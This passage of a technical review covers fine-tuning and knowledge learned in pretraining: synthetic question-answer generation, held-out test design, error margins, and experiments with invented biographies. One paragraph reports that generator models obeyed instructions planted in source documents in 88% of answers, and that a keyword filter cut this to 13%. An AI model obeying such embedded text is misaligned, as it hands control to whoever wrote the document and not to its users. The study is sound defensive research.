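The researchers also exchanged blocks of layers between base and tuned models. On MMLU, this changed the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, too little to show which layers matter.

Chopra used a finer-grained tool, a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of up to 262,144. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as program code or polite refusals. Chopra compared the model before and after training on 2,000 examples of logical inference. In a late layer, the activations had a cosine similarity of 0.960, where 1 means the same direction, but the features had a similarity of only 0.557. In an early layer, the figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

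The two measurements are compatible. A cosine of 0.960 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, so two activations of equal length differ by 28% of that length, which isn't negligible. The autoencoder also sets a feature to zero below a threshold, so a modest shift can switch many features on or off.

Four of the ten disrupted features that Chopra classified in the late layer concerned program code, although the training data contained none. This fits the view that fine-tuning disturbs more than the task requires, but ten features is a very small sample. The autoencoder was also trained on the model before fine-tuning, so it may describe the changed activations less well, which would exaggerate the difference.

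Chopra started with Gemma 3 1B IT, which Google had already instruction-tuned, rather than a base model. The experiment shows what further training on a narrow task does to a small assistant. Its measurements began after the model had learned to respond to instructions, so they don't capture what happened inside the model during that earlier training.

### Predicting the tuned model from the base model

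If fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model already has, then models that do better before fine-tuning should also do better after it. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (*The Magic Correlations*, 2026) tested this by pretraining small models on nine different mixtures of text and giving them all the same supervised fine-tuning. For each of 20 tests, they calculated the correlation between accuracy before and after fine-tuning across the nine mixtures.

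The average correlation between the base and tuned models' scores was about 0.5 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.6 for models with 1 billion. Even at 0.6, the base models' scores account for only about a third of the variation between the tuned models. For confidence, the probability that a model gives to its chosen answer, the correlation fell from about 0.7 in the smaller models to 0.4 in the larger ones, so fine-tuning seems to have rearranged the larger models' confidence more.

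The correlations behind these averages varied widely between subjects. They were fairly high for science and common sense, but weak for tests such as WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For two tests, they were negative in the smaller models. Fan and colleagues think fine-tuning reorganizes how models handle such fine points of language. The differences could also be due to chance. With only nine mixtures, a correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9. Models this small may also be close to guessing on the harder tests, which would make their ranking mostly luck.

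The science tests come closest to closed-book question answering, since they depend on facts the model must already have learned. Pretraining scores were a better guide on these tests than on tests of language understanding. This is what one would expect if the facts come from pretraining and fine-tuning mainly affects how the model uses them.

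## How are question-answer pairs made from one narrow source, and how is the result tested?

When a developer tunes a model on many kinds of demonstrations, it is hard to tell what the model learned from them and what it already knew. A narrow source makes this easier. If every training pair asks where some fictional person was born, and the tuned model can explain photosynthesis, it didn't learn that explanation from the pairs. But generated pairs can leave out much of their source, and a model can score well on a test by memorizing answers, formatting them better or guessing well.

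### Pairs that teach answering and pairs that carry facts

Developers train on question-answer pairs for two reasons. Sometimes the facts were already in the model's pretraining data, and the pairs give it practice in stating them when asked. Other times the facts are new, for example from a company's manuals, and the pairs have to teach them. A small set of pairs may be enough for practice, but pairs that teach new facts have to cover every fact the model should learn.

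Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, ran an experiment that helps to separate the two. They trained one model on the text of an IBM technical manual, and another on the same text plus generated question-answer pairs from its first three chapters. Both then answered questions without seeing the manual. On the first three chapters, the pairs raised accuracy from 52.8% to 79.2%. On the last two chapters, which had no pairs, accuracy rose only from 66.0% to 68.6%.

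Bhushan and colleagues conclude that training on pairs from part of a text also helps a model answer questions about the rest, as earlier experiments on synthetic biographies had suggested. Their own evidence for this is weak. Judging by the percentages, the gain on the last two chapters is 5 more correct answers out of about 188, and a score on that many questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Training on the pairs could also do little to improve question answering in general, because the researchers added the resulting weight changes to a model that was already instruction-tuned. The large gain on the first three chapters is much better evidence that models can learn facts from pairs.

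### Four ways to make the pairs

A program can make the pairs from a table that has a row for each person and a column for each attribute, such as birthplace or employer. It inserts the names into question templates and copies the answers from the table. Three wordings for each of five attributes would give 15,000 pairs about 1,000 people. The researcher knows every correct answer and exactly which facts the pairs contain, and can invent the people so that they don't appear in any model's earlier training data. The drawback is that the wording is repetitive, though a second model can reword the pairs to make them more varied. *The Future of Facts* (2026) used two commercial models to help produce 150 invented facts, each with ten paraphrased training sentences.

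Software prompts a model to write questions about a passage, and the same model or another one answers them from the passage. Many of the questions make no sense without the passage. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, give the example "What club does Helen like?" A model trained to answer such questions from memory would have to guess which Helen is meant. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, solved this problem in their test questions by adding the article's title and author to each one.

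**Questions for existing passages.** A passage may already contain a good answer, so the model only has to write a question that fits it. FineInstructions does this at pretraining scale. Patel and colleagues collected real queries from chat logs, search engines and forums, and a small model turned about 18 million of them into templates by replacing specific names with blanks. Software then matched the templates to web documents, and another small model filled in the blanks and marked the part of the document that answered the question. At least 80% of each answer had to be copied from the document. A judge model graded the pairs from 1 to 5, and only those graded 4 or 5 were kept. The method produced about 1.08 billion pairs from one large collection of web text.

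The researchers then trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on these pairs alone. On MixEval, a mixture of questions from academic tests, the model trained on the pairs scored 33.0%, compared with 24.0% for a model trained on the same number of tokens of the original documents and 27.1% for one trained on an earlier set of generated questions and answers. FineInstructions uses a broad source rather than a narrow one, but it shows that question-answer pairs can be more than a small addition at the end of training.

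Self-Instruct (2022) starts from a few tasks written by people. A model sees a random handful of them and writes new ones, which join the pool for the next round. The Alpaca dataset came from a similar method. *PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared a Self-Instruct dataset with later ones by fine-tuning the same Llama 3 base model on each. The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 8.9% after training on 100,000 Self-Instruct examples and 32.8% after training on 30,000 of PiKa's own examples. To keep the requests varied, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o write each one in the role of a different person. They also selected for difficult requests and long, highly rated responses, so the gap can't be attributed to variety alone.

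Xu, Samia and Liu (2026) use neither seeds nor documents in *DS²-INSTRUCT*. They start from a task description, have a model list relevant keywords, and ask for questions about each keyword at six levels of difficulty, from recall to original work. They found that Self-Instruct's mathematics questions clustered around a few verb-noun combinations. Their own mathematics set has a similar weakness. Its combinations occur 6.2 times on average, with a standard deviation of 149, which is about what you would get if a single stock phrase appeared in nearly all of 6,000 questions.

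### What the generator leaves out

A model that chooses its own questions covers a document unevenly. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) traced thousands of generated questions and other requests back to the text that supported them. The sources were a research paper, a set of long clinical documents and a larger set of research papers. The requests eventually drew on 75% to 94% of the text, but the early requests accounted for most of that coverage, and later ones kept returning to the same places. Within one type of prompt, much of the text supported either no requests or at least five.

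Varying the prompts spread the questions across the source less than one might expect. The researchers used five kinds of prompt, including ones for factual questions, summaries and practical uses. For the single research paper, 55% to 68% of the text used by either of any two kinds of prompt was used by both. Layout also influenced the choice of passage. When the researchers left a dull paragraph unchanged but put a banner above it calling it the most important passage, the share of questions about it rose from 25% to 36%.

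Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, measured the loss of facts. They compared their own method with two established ones, WRAP and Nemotron-CC, which give a model a passage and let it decide what to write. Their method first extracts individual facts, then requests text about each one. For questions, the model receives a fact as the answer and writes a question that leads to it. All three methods started from the same Wikipedia pages. The last column shows a 7-billion-parameter model's score on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many little-known subjects, after training on 20 billion tokens of text from each method. The model scored 23.1% before this training.

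| Method | Facts stated in the generated text | On pages with 100 or more facts | PopQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | 73.0% | 61.2% | 25.7% |
| Nemotron-CC | 77.0% | 66.5% | 26.4% |
| AFCS | 85.1% | 82.5% | 29.8% |

Wang and colleagues inspected 200 of the missing facts. The generators tended to leave out individual table rows, as well as people and places mentioned only in passing. They also made dates vaguer, for example by giving the year without the month and day.

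Covering more facts seems to matter more than asking several questions about each one. In versions trained only on question-answer pairs, and for the same amount of training, dropping half the facts lowered PopQA accuracy from 27.0% to 24.8%, while keeping every fact but only one question about each lowered it to 25.7%.

Question-answer pairs that cover a source unevenly can also make a model less accurate. Bhushan and colleagues generated pairs from a set of magazine-style articles. One passage discussed both short-term and long-term risks of AI, but most of the questions were about the short-term ones. Models trained on these pairs often gave a short-term risk when asked about a long-term one, even when the prompt included the correct passage. Two methods that relied on such pairs lowered closed-book accuracy on the articles from 17.6% to about 11%.

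### Errors and stray instructions

Some generated pairs are faulty. Alimaskina and colleagues found that when a 4-billion-parameter model generated requests about the single research paper, 13% had no reliable support in the text and another 14% still contained unfilled blanks from the prompt. A 32-billion-parameter model left no blanks, but 12% of its requests lacked reliable support. Both models made far fewer errors on the larger set of research papers.

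Leftover web code is a bigger problem, because generators treat it as important content. The researchers scattered copies of a meaningless block of HTML through the documents. Averaged over six generators, between 53% and 85% of the questions were then about the block, depending on the documents. Assigning each question to a particular sentence in advance lowered this to between 17% and 53%, but such questions may miss facts that depend on several sentences.

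Documents can also contain text that reads like an instruction, such as a notice to refuse all requests. The model that writes the answers should treat this text as part of the document, but usually follows it. Alimaskina and colleagues inserted 17 kinds of instruction into passages and found that six models followed them in 88% of answers on average. Larger models were not safer. For example, when asked to summarize a passage whose inserted text forbade summaries, the smallest Qwen3 model tested followed the inserted text 26% of the time and the largest 95%.

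A simple filter that deletes sentences and paragraphs with suspicious keywords or phrasing cut the average from 88% to 13% and kept nearly all of the ordinary text. The researchers wrote the test instructions themselves, so the filter may do worse on wording they did not anticipate. They also measured the damage only in the generated data, not in a model trained on it.

Contamination can also make a model look better than it is. If a generated question also appears in the test, the tuned model may only be repeating its training. Patel and colleagues removed queries and pairs that shared sequences of words with common tests. This catches copies but not paraphrases, which is a good reason to hold out whole people or documents rather than individual questions.

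### The question-answer baseline in the EntiGraph work

*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis, contains one of the clearest comparisons between question-answer pairs and other generated text. It expands on EntiGraph, a method Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024 for teaching a model the contents of a small set of documents. EntiGraph has GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in a document, then write about how two or three of them are related. From 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens, it produced 455 million tokens of new text.

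The test consists of 4,609 multiple-choice questions that people wrote about the articles. Llama 3 8B scored 39.5% before the extra training and 56.2% after training on the EntiGraph text. Training on the original articles lowered the score slightly, and training on ordinary paraphrases helped much less than training on the EntiGraph text.

To make the question-answer baseline, Yang asked GPT-4 to paraphrase each article as a series of questions and answers, and repeated the request until there were 28 million tokens. Training on these pairs raised accuracy sharply, to a level Yang describes as similar to EntiGraph's final performance, with a sixteenth as much text. The pairs were expensive, at more than $5,000, because GPT-4 had to read a whole article each time to write a short set of them. Yang argues that EntiGraph works better for the same money, and its text isn't tied to one task.

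Yang calls the baseline supervised fine-tuning, but trained the model on the question-answer pairs with the same procedure used for the other texts, so it apparently learned to predict the questions as well as the answers. The baseline is good evidence that a model can learn facts from such pairs. It provides little evidence about whether pairs teach a model to use facts from elsewhere, because the generator had written pairs about every article in the test.

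### A ladder of held-out tests

Researchers can test what a model learned from narrow question-answer pairs by asking it questions that are less and less like the training questions. For example, the pairs might ask about the birthplaces and universities of certain fictional people, whose biographies were all in the pretraining text.

1. **Reworded questions.** The model answers new wordings of questions from the pairs. Success shows that it learned more than a fixed string of words, but the answers themselves were in the fine-tuning data.
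2. **Unseen individuals.** The questions ask for the birthplaces of people who appear in the biographies but not in the pairs. The model now has to draw the answer from pretraining.
3. **Unseen attributes.** The questions ask about employers, which the biographies mention but the pairs never do. This tests whether the model learned to answer questions about people or only to look up two kinds of fact.
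4. **Unrelated questions.** The model explains photosynthesis or suggests a dinner menu. Here the pairs supply neither the facts nor the kind of question.

The questions should take the same form at every level of testing. In *The Future of Facts*, eight open models learned to judge whether a statement of an invented fact was true before they could produce the fact themselves. A model could therefore score higher on yes-or-no questions about unseen individuals than on open questions about reworded pairs, even if it had learned the reworded facts more thoroughly.

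*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) trained small models on questions generated by a rule-based program, then tested them on new generated questions, including harder ones, and on questions about the real world. Scores rose on all of the real-world tests. The paper used reinforcement learning, so its results are not direct evidence about supervised fine-tuning, but the same tests would work for either method.

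### What to compare the score with

A score on any of these tests means little without something to compare it with. At least four comparisons are useful.

The test should compare the fine-tuned model with the base model answering the same questions with a few worked examples in its prompt. If the base model gets no examples, nearly any fine-tuning will look like a large improvement. If the base model with examples does as well as the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning on the pairs has made an existing ability easier to use.

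A model trained on shuffled answers sees the same questions and answers, but each answer is paired with the wrong person. The answers to birthplace questions are still cities, and each city appears as often as before. If this model does as well on unseen individuals as one trained on correct pairs, the correctness of the pairs didn't matter. If it does worse, the correct pairs may have taught the other model to retrieve facts, or the shuffled pairs may have taught this one to ignore the facts it has.

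Comparing the narrow source with a broad instruction set of equal size shows whether the narrow source has any special effect. Size can be measured in pairs or in tokens, and 2,500 one-word answers contain far fewer tokens than 2,500 essays. Xu and colleagues gave each method 6,000 pairs, while Patel and colleagues matched the number of tokens. Ideally, a researcher would run both comparisons.

The last comparison uses a simple program instead of a language model. The program counts the answers to each kind of question and always gives the most common one. If Chicago is the most common birthplace and a fifth of the fictional people were born there, the program gets 20% of the birthplace questions right, even though it ignores which person each question is about.

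Format and correctness also need separate scores. A response could count as well formed if it gives one answer of the right kind and then stops, and as correct if its first answer is right, whatever follows. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Peru. A base model that writes "Lima" and then six more questions is correct but badly formed. A tuned model that replies "Cusco" and stops is well formed but wrong. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* tested whether format explained its results by rewarding some models only for putting their answers between the required tags. Those models' correctness scores did not improve, so format could not explain the gains from the full training.

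### An invented example

Suppose a researcher invents 1,000 people and gives each a birth city, birth year, university, field of study and employer. The researcher pretrains a model on all 1,000 biographies, then picks 500 people at random and fine-tunes the model on 2,500 question-answer pairs, one for each attribute of each person. To test an attribute left out of fine-tuning, the researcher fine-tunes a second copy of the pretrained model without the 500 pairs about employers and asks it for the employers of the other 500 people.

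Suppose the program that always gives the most common answer gets 12% of the questions about people right, and the base model, given no examples, gets 5% on every test. The table shows four possible results for the tuned models, in percent.

| Reworded questions | Unseen people | Unseen attribute | Unrelated questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 12 | 12 | 5 | The model memorized the pairs and otherwise guesses common answers. |
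| 95 | 60 | 12 | 5 | It can retrieve facts from the biographies, but only the kinds it practiced. |
| 95 | 60 | 55 | 5 | It can answer questions about these people in general. |
| 95 | 60 | 55 | 40 | It has become better at answering questions of many kinds. |

The score on reworded questions is the same in every row, so a researcher who ran only that test could not tell these cases apart.

The comparisons can change the explanation for a score. In the second row, the fine-tuned model scores 60% on unseen people. If the base model reaches 58% with five worked examples in the prompt, fine-tuning has mostly replaced those examples. If it reaches only 15%, fine-tuning on the pairs has achieved something the examples could not. If a model trained on an equally large but broad instruction set also scores 60%, the training questions did not need to be about people.

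If 98% of the responses about unseen people in the first row are well formed, the model has learned the format of an answer from the pairs, but its neat, confident answers about these people are usually wrong. A score that combined format and correctness would hide the wrong answers.

### How precise is a score of 60%?

Any test uses only a sample of the possible questions, so the score depends partly on luck. If the model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the usual 95% margin is

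margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model scores 60% on 400 questions, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 4.8 points, so its true accuracy could easily be 56% or 64%. The margin for the difference between two models tested on separate sets of 400 questions is larger, at nearly 7 points, so scores of 60% and 55% would not clearly show that one model is better. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their results question by question usually narrows this margin.

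The formula assumes that each question is a fresh draw, which is reasonable if the 400 questions concern 400 different people. The researcher might instead ask about all five attributes of 80 people. A model that has stored one person's biography well will tend to get several of that person's questions right, so the fifth question adds less information than the first. With m questions per person and a correlation of ρ between the results for the same person, 400 questions are worth only

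n_effective = 400 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a 400-question test asks five questions about each person, and the correctness of answers about the same person has a correlation of 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 133 independent questions, and the margin of error grows from 4.8 to 8.3 points. If the model always got either all five right or all five wrong, the test would be equivalent to 80 independent questions, and the margin would be 10.7 points. Asking one question about each of 400 people avoids this problem with the same number of questions.

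The EntiGraph test has the same structure, with about 17 questions for each article. Treating all 4,609 questions as independent gives a margin of 1.4 points around the final score. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between questions on the same article would raise the margin to about 2.3 points, which is still far too small to explain a gain of nearly 17 points.

None of these margins includes variation from chance in training. Training on a different random choice of 500 people, or on the same pairs in a different order, could produce a model with a different true accuracy. Adding test questions can't measure this variation, so the researcher has to repeat the fine-tuning several times and report how much the scores vary.

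## Can the tuned model answer from facts it met only in pretraining?

The tuned model can answer from facts it met only in pretraining if the pretraining text presented them in varied ways. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran a much larger version of the experiment with invented people. They pretrained a small model on biographies of 100,000 such people, fine-tuned it on questions about half of them, and tested it on questions about the other half. When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6% correctly.

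### The biographies and the questions

Each person has a unique full name and six attributes. A program drew the birth date, birth city, university, major and employer independently at random, so none of these can be worked out from the others. The sixth, the city where the person works, is always the location of the employer's headquarters. For each attribute, the program picked one of about 50 sentence templates. The table shows one person's biography, sentence by sentence, with the matching questions.

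| Attribute | Sentence in the biography | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. | What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger? |
| Birth city | She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ. | What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger? |
| University | She received mentorship and guidance from faculty members at Massachusetts Institute of Technology. | Which university did Anya Briar Forger study? |
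| Major | She completed her education with a focus on Communications. | What major did Anya Briar Forger study? |
| Employer | She had a professional role at Meta Platforms. | Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for? |
| City of work | She was employed in Menlo Park, CA. | Where did Anya Briar Forger work? |

In the basic version, every biography follows this order and gives the name only once, at the start. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch on these biographies alone, for about 540 passes. By the end, it predicted the attributes from the preceding text with more than 99% accuracy per token.

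They then fine-tuned the model on all six questions about 50,000 people and tested it on the other 50,000. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

### One biography or five

With one biography per person, full fine-tuning produced almost perfect answers about the people in the fine-tuning data, but accuracy on people seen only in pretraining averaged just 9.7% across the six questions. Even that figure overstates how well the model did. It got 33% of birth dates right, probably because the date comes straight after the name. For the city of work, it could have scored 13.7% by always answering New York, where that share of the companies have their headquarters. These two scores alone would give an average of 7.8%, even if every answer to the other four questions were wrong. A model with 682 million parameters, pretrained for 1,350 passes, also failed.

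Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the biographies but kept the model and the amount of training the same.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about unseen people |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| One set of sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

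With five versions of each biography, the model read each version only about a fifth as often, so the gain came from variety, not extra reading. Shuffling each biography only once made the result worse. The order then differed between people, but the model still saw each person's facts in one order.

Repeating the full name in every sentence instead of using pronouns also helped, and adding French translations raised accuracy to about 40%. The researchers also had a Llama model write more natural biographies, and adding more versions of these improved the results.

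### Adding questions to pretraining

A model can also learn to answer from one biography per person if its pretraining data includes questions. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a new model on all the biographies mixed with questions about half of the people. It correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, or 77.7% with the biographies written by Llama.

Questions made up 80% of the mixture, far more than in ordinary pretraining data. Allen-Zhu and Li note that only 2% of the original Llama's training tokens came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Their model first memorized the answers to the training questions, then learned the biographies of the same people, and only later learned to answer questions about everyone else. The researchers compare this to students who study to pass a test.

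*It's All Training* (2026) gives some support for putting questions in pretraining on a broader scale. A 600-million-parameter model pretrained on synthetic queries and answers scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two similar models pretrained on web text or documents and then fine-tuned. However, the synthetic data differed from the other text in content and quality, so the question format may explain only part of the gap.

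### Where the model stores a fact

To find out why variety matters, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, small classifiers that predict something from a model's internal activations. They froze the pretrained model, apart from a small adjustment to its input layer, and ran biographies through it. They used linear probes at six points in each biography, just before each attribute, to predict all the attributes still to come.

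With single biographies, a probe could predict the employer only about 2% of the time until the text reached the words just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. With five shuffled versions, accuracy was 99.9% before any of the attributes had appeared. In the first case, the model had learned something like

p(Meta Platforms | name, birth date, birth city, university, major) ≈ 1

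but not

p(Meta Platforms | name) ≈ 1

Pretraining on a fixed order never requires the second probability to be high, because the employer always comes after the other four facts. When the order varies, the name is the only clue that always comes before the employer, so the model learns to connect the two directly.

A question about Anya's employer includes her name but none of the sentences that came before the employer in her biography. Fine-tuning can teach the model to read an employer from its activations at a person's name, but this doesn't help if the activations at Anya's name don't contain her employer. The fine-tuning data have no information about her either. The model would have to work through her birth date, birth city, university and major internally before it could reach the employer, because the test required an immediate answer and didn't let it recite the biography first.

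The researchers tried many fine-tuning settings, including LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place. LoRA improved the result only slightly, so the failure is unlikely to come from fine-tuning erasing the biographies.

A second kind of probe used only a person's name as input, and its accuracy closely tracked question-answering accuracy across the different sets of biographies. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because training a classifier to predict attributes from names is almost the same task as fine-tuning a model to answer the questions, so the two would probably succeed and fail together anyway. The probes at different points in the text are more informative because they show when each fact becomes available.

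The probes also explain some of the remaining errors. In one set of biographies, the university always came before the major, although the order of the sentence pairs varied. Probes predicted the major much better after the university had appeared, even when each person had several biographies. The city of work was often the hardest attribute to extract because it depends entirely on the employer, and the model tended to link it to the company rather than the person.

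### How well-documented people help the rest

A model can sometimes answer questions about a fact it met in only one version, if it saw several versions of other facts. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five shuffled biographies each, while the original 100,000 people kept a single biography in random order. After fine-tuning on questions about the celebrities only, the model's accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With biographies written by Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

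The celebrities' biographies probably taught the model to attach facts to names, and it then did the same for people with only one biography. Probes support this, since they could recover facts about those people earlier in the text. The effect was smaller when the two groups' biographies had different formats, such as when only the celebrities' sentences varied in order. Replacing the celebrities' biographies with text from Wikipedia and books did not help, so more varied English alone was not enough.

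Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation in *How do language models learn facts?*. They trained models on similar biographies and tested them on new wordings. The models first learned which values were common, such as the most frequent cities. Their performance then plateaued for a long time before they learned facts about individuals. The length of the plateau grew roughly in proportion to the number of people.

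During the plateau, the models gradually learned to attend to a person's name when predicting an attribute. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one already past this stage, the plateau disappeared. Including some people in the training data more often than others also shortened it, probably because a model must train on the same person several times to learn that attributes belong to individuals. But too much repetition caused overfitting. One successful schedule began with a small group of people and added the rest later.

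Zucchet and colleagues measured how well models completed biographies, not how well they answered questions. Fine-tuning on entirely new people quickly damaged the knowledge their models had stored, but fine-tuning on people from the pretraining data did not, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's success with varied biographies.

### Later experiments on unseen people

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) studied how to make models forget facts. They first trained GPT-2 models with 20 million to 210 million parameters on 10,000 biographies of invented people and on questions about half of them. The models scored about 80% on questions about the other half. One group's biographies appeared ten times as often, in varied wordings. The models learned to answer questions about this group sooner, but their final score on it was close to their score on the rest.

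Krishnan and colleagues mixed the questions with the biographies from the start, which the main experiment did not do, so their result should be compared with the 86.6% from mixed training. They also scored answers with Rouge-L, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, while Allen-Zhu and Li required an exact match.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment more closely in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They pretrained GPT-2 Small on five shuffled biographies for each of 100,000 people, then fine-tuned it on questions about some of them. The model correctly answered 97% of simple questions about people who had not appeared in any fine-tuning question. The high score with varied biographies therefore does not depend on one team's code.

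### Facts late in a document

Because a model can learn to rely on everything that precedes a fact, facts near the end of a document should be harder to extract. *Where is the answer?* (Saito, Sohn and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training Llama-2 chat models on Wikipedia summaries about films from 2023 and on questions about some of those films. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers about the other films, grouped by the summary sentence that contained the answer.

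| Model and training | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, ordinary | 40.9 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| 7 billion, with random tokens | 60.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 21.3 |
| 70 billion, ordinary | 65.3 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| 70 billion, with random tokens | 70.8 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 39.5 | 38.0 | 36.0 |

Part of the gap could arise because first sentences often state simple facts, such as who made a film. Saito and colleagues therefore moved the first sentence to later positions and trained a separate model for each position. Accuracy on questions about its content still fell as the sentence moved later, even though its wording stayed the same. The models had memorized the summaries almost perfectly, so they had stored the facts, but in a form they could not use to answer the questions.

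In the rows marked "with random tokens", the researchers replaced some of the input tokens with random ones but left the tokens to be predicted unchanged, so the model could no longer rely on the exact preceding text. This helped at every position and, in the largest model, nearly removed the effect of moving the first sentence. But it still worked less well than putting the document in the prompt. ChatGPT judged the 7-billion-parameter model correct 90.6% of the time when the prompt contained the right summary, compared with 50.8% for the best model without it.

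### Getting more out of the same documents

In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of random replacement to teach an instruction-tuned Mistral model the contents of technical manuals, descriptions of fictitious companies and Wikipedia text. Average accuracy was 27.7%, compared with 17.6% for ordinary training. On the company descriptions, a version that hid tokens instead of replacing them scored about 27% with the original text alone, while ordinary training on nine times as much text, made by paraphrasing, scored about 22%. Combining token hiding with paraphrasing worked best.

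Even changing a document's formatting without changing its words can help. In *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) put documents in quotation marks or brackets, indented them, or inserted extra spaces. They also used sharpness-aware minimization, which favors weights where small changes do not raise the loss much. They trained Qwen 2 1.5B, already pretrained on broad text, on one biography of each of 1,000 invented people. With one example question in the prompt, accuracy was 7.1% after ordinary training and 43.2% with both methods. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the methods raised accuracy much less, from 52.8% to 57.9%, so fine-tuning could also provide much of their benefit.

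Paraphrasing does not always help. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), Lee, Huang and colleagues continued pretraining OLMo-2 models on scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports. Paraphrases helped models with at least 7 billion parameters when batches were small, but the benefit shrank as batches grew. Larger batches contain more general text, which, like paraphrasing, prevents overfitting to the new documents. This may explain why Allen-Zhu and Li, who used small batches, saw large gains from rewording, while Hoyeon Chang and colleagues (2024), who used much larger batches, found that paraphrases made factual learning worse.

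Rewriting a document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers worked better. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions after training with large batches. All the trained versions received the same number of tokens about the documents.

| Training text | Facts stated in the document | Conclusions drawn from its facts |
|---|---|---|
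| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and rewritten versions | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Rewritten versions only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The rewritten versions contained the exact answers less often than the originals did, so copying the right words cannot explain the gain. But the gains on stated facts are modest, and answering a multiple-choice question is easier than producing an answer. The advantage grew with model size and was almost absent at 1 billion parameters.

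### Stating a fact and using it

A model that can state a fact may still be unable to use it in any other way. In Part 3.2 of their series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) took the model pretrained on five shuffled biographies per person, which could give almost anyone's birth date or major, and fine-tuned it on new questions that required one further step. Some asked whether a person's birth month was even. Others compared two people's majors, using an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 for each major.

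The table shows accuracy on unseen people after training on questions about 50,000 others. In the last column, the model had learned to write down the relevant facts, such as the two majors, before answering.

| Question | Guessing | Immediate answer | Facts written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which of two people has the later birth month? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
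| Which of two people has the luckier major? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| What is the difference in luckiness? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The nearly perfect results in the last column show that the model had learned both the majors and their luckiness scores. But it could not retrieve two majors and compare them in a single step, and its immediate answers were still close to guessing after 2.5 million training examples. Practice with the facts written out did not help much when the model later had to answer without them. Sometimes it could not state part of a fact, such as a birth year, unless it first gave the month and day.

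The model almost completely failed to answer questions in the reverse direction. It could give Anya's birthplace, but it could not identify a person from their birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Accuracy stayed near zero even when the question included all the attributes and asked only for a first name, and even when pretraining included such questions. Accuracy improved only when the biographies put some attributes before the name. Other researchers call this the reversal curse.

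Different training methods can reduce the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text and show the curse much less. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that such methods succeeded only when training required the model to predict the name itself. Its probes suggest that the models store the forward and reverse versions of a fact as separate entries rather than as one fact that works in both directions.

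Combining two facts is also difficult. Karmim and colleagues gave each invented person a closest friend and asked questions such as when that friend was born. Their models scored about 97% on single facts about unseen people but only about 1% on these two-step questions. Pretraining on text that combined facts about some people raised accuracy to as much as 76% on new questions about those people, but accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% for people who had never appeared in such text.

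Allen-Zhu and Li found similar weaknesses in GPT-4 in 2023. It could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8%. Those scores are now out of date. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which provides the missing step when they need to compare or combine facts. Writing out the reasoning doesn't directly solve reverse questions, because the model still has to come up with the right name to start from.

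### Do the results apply to large models?

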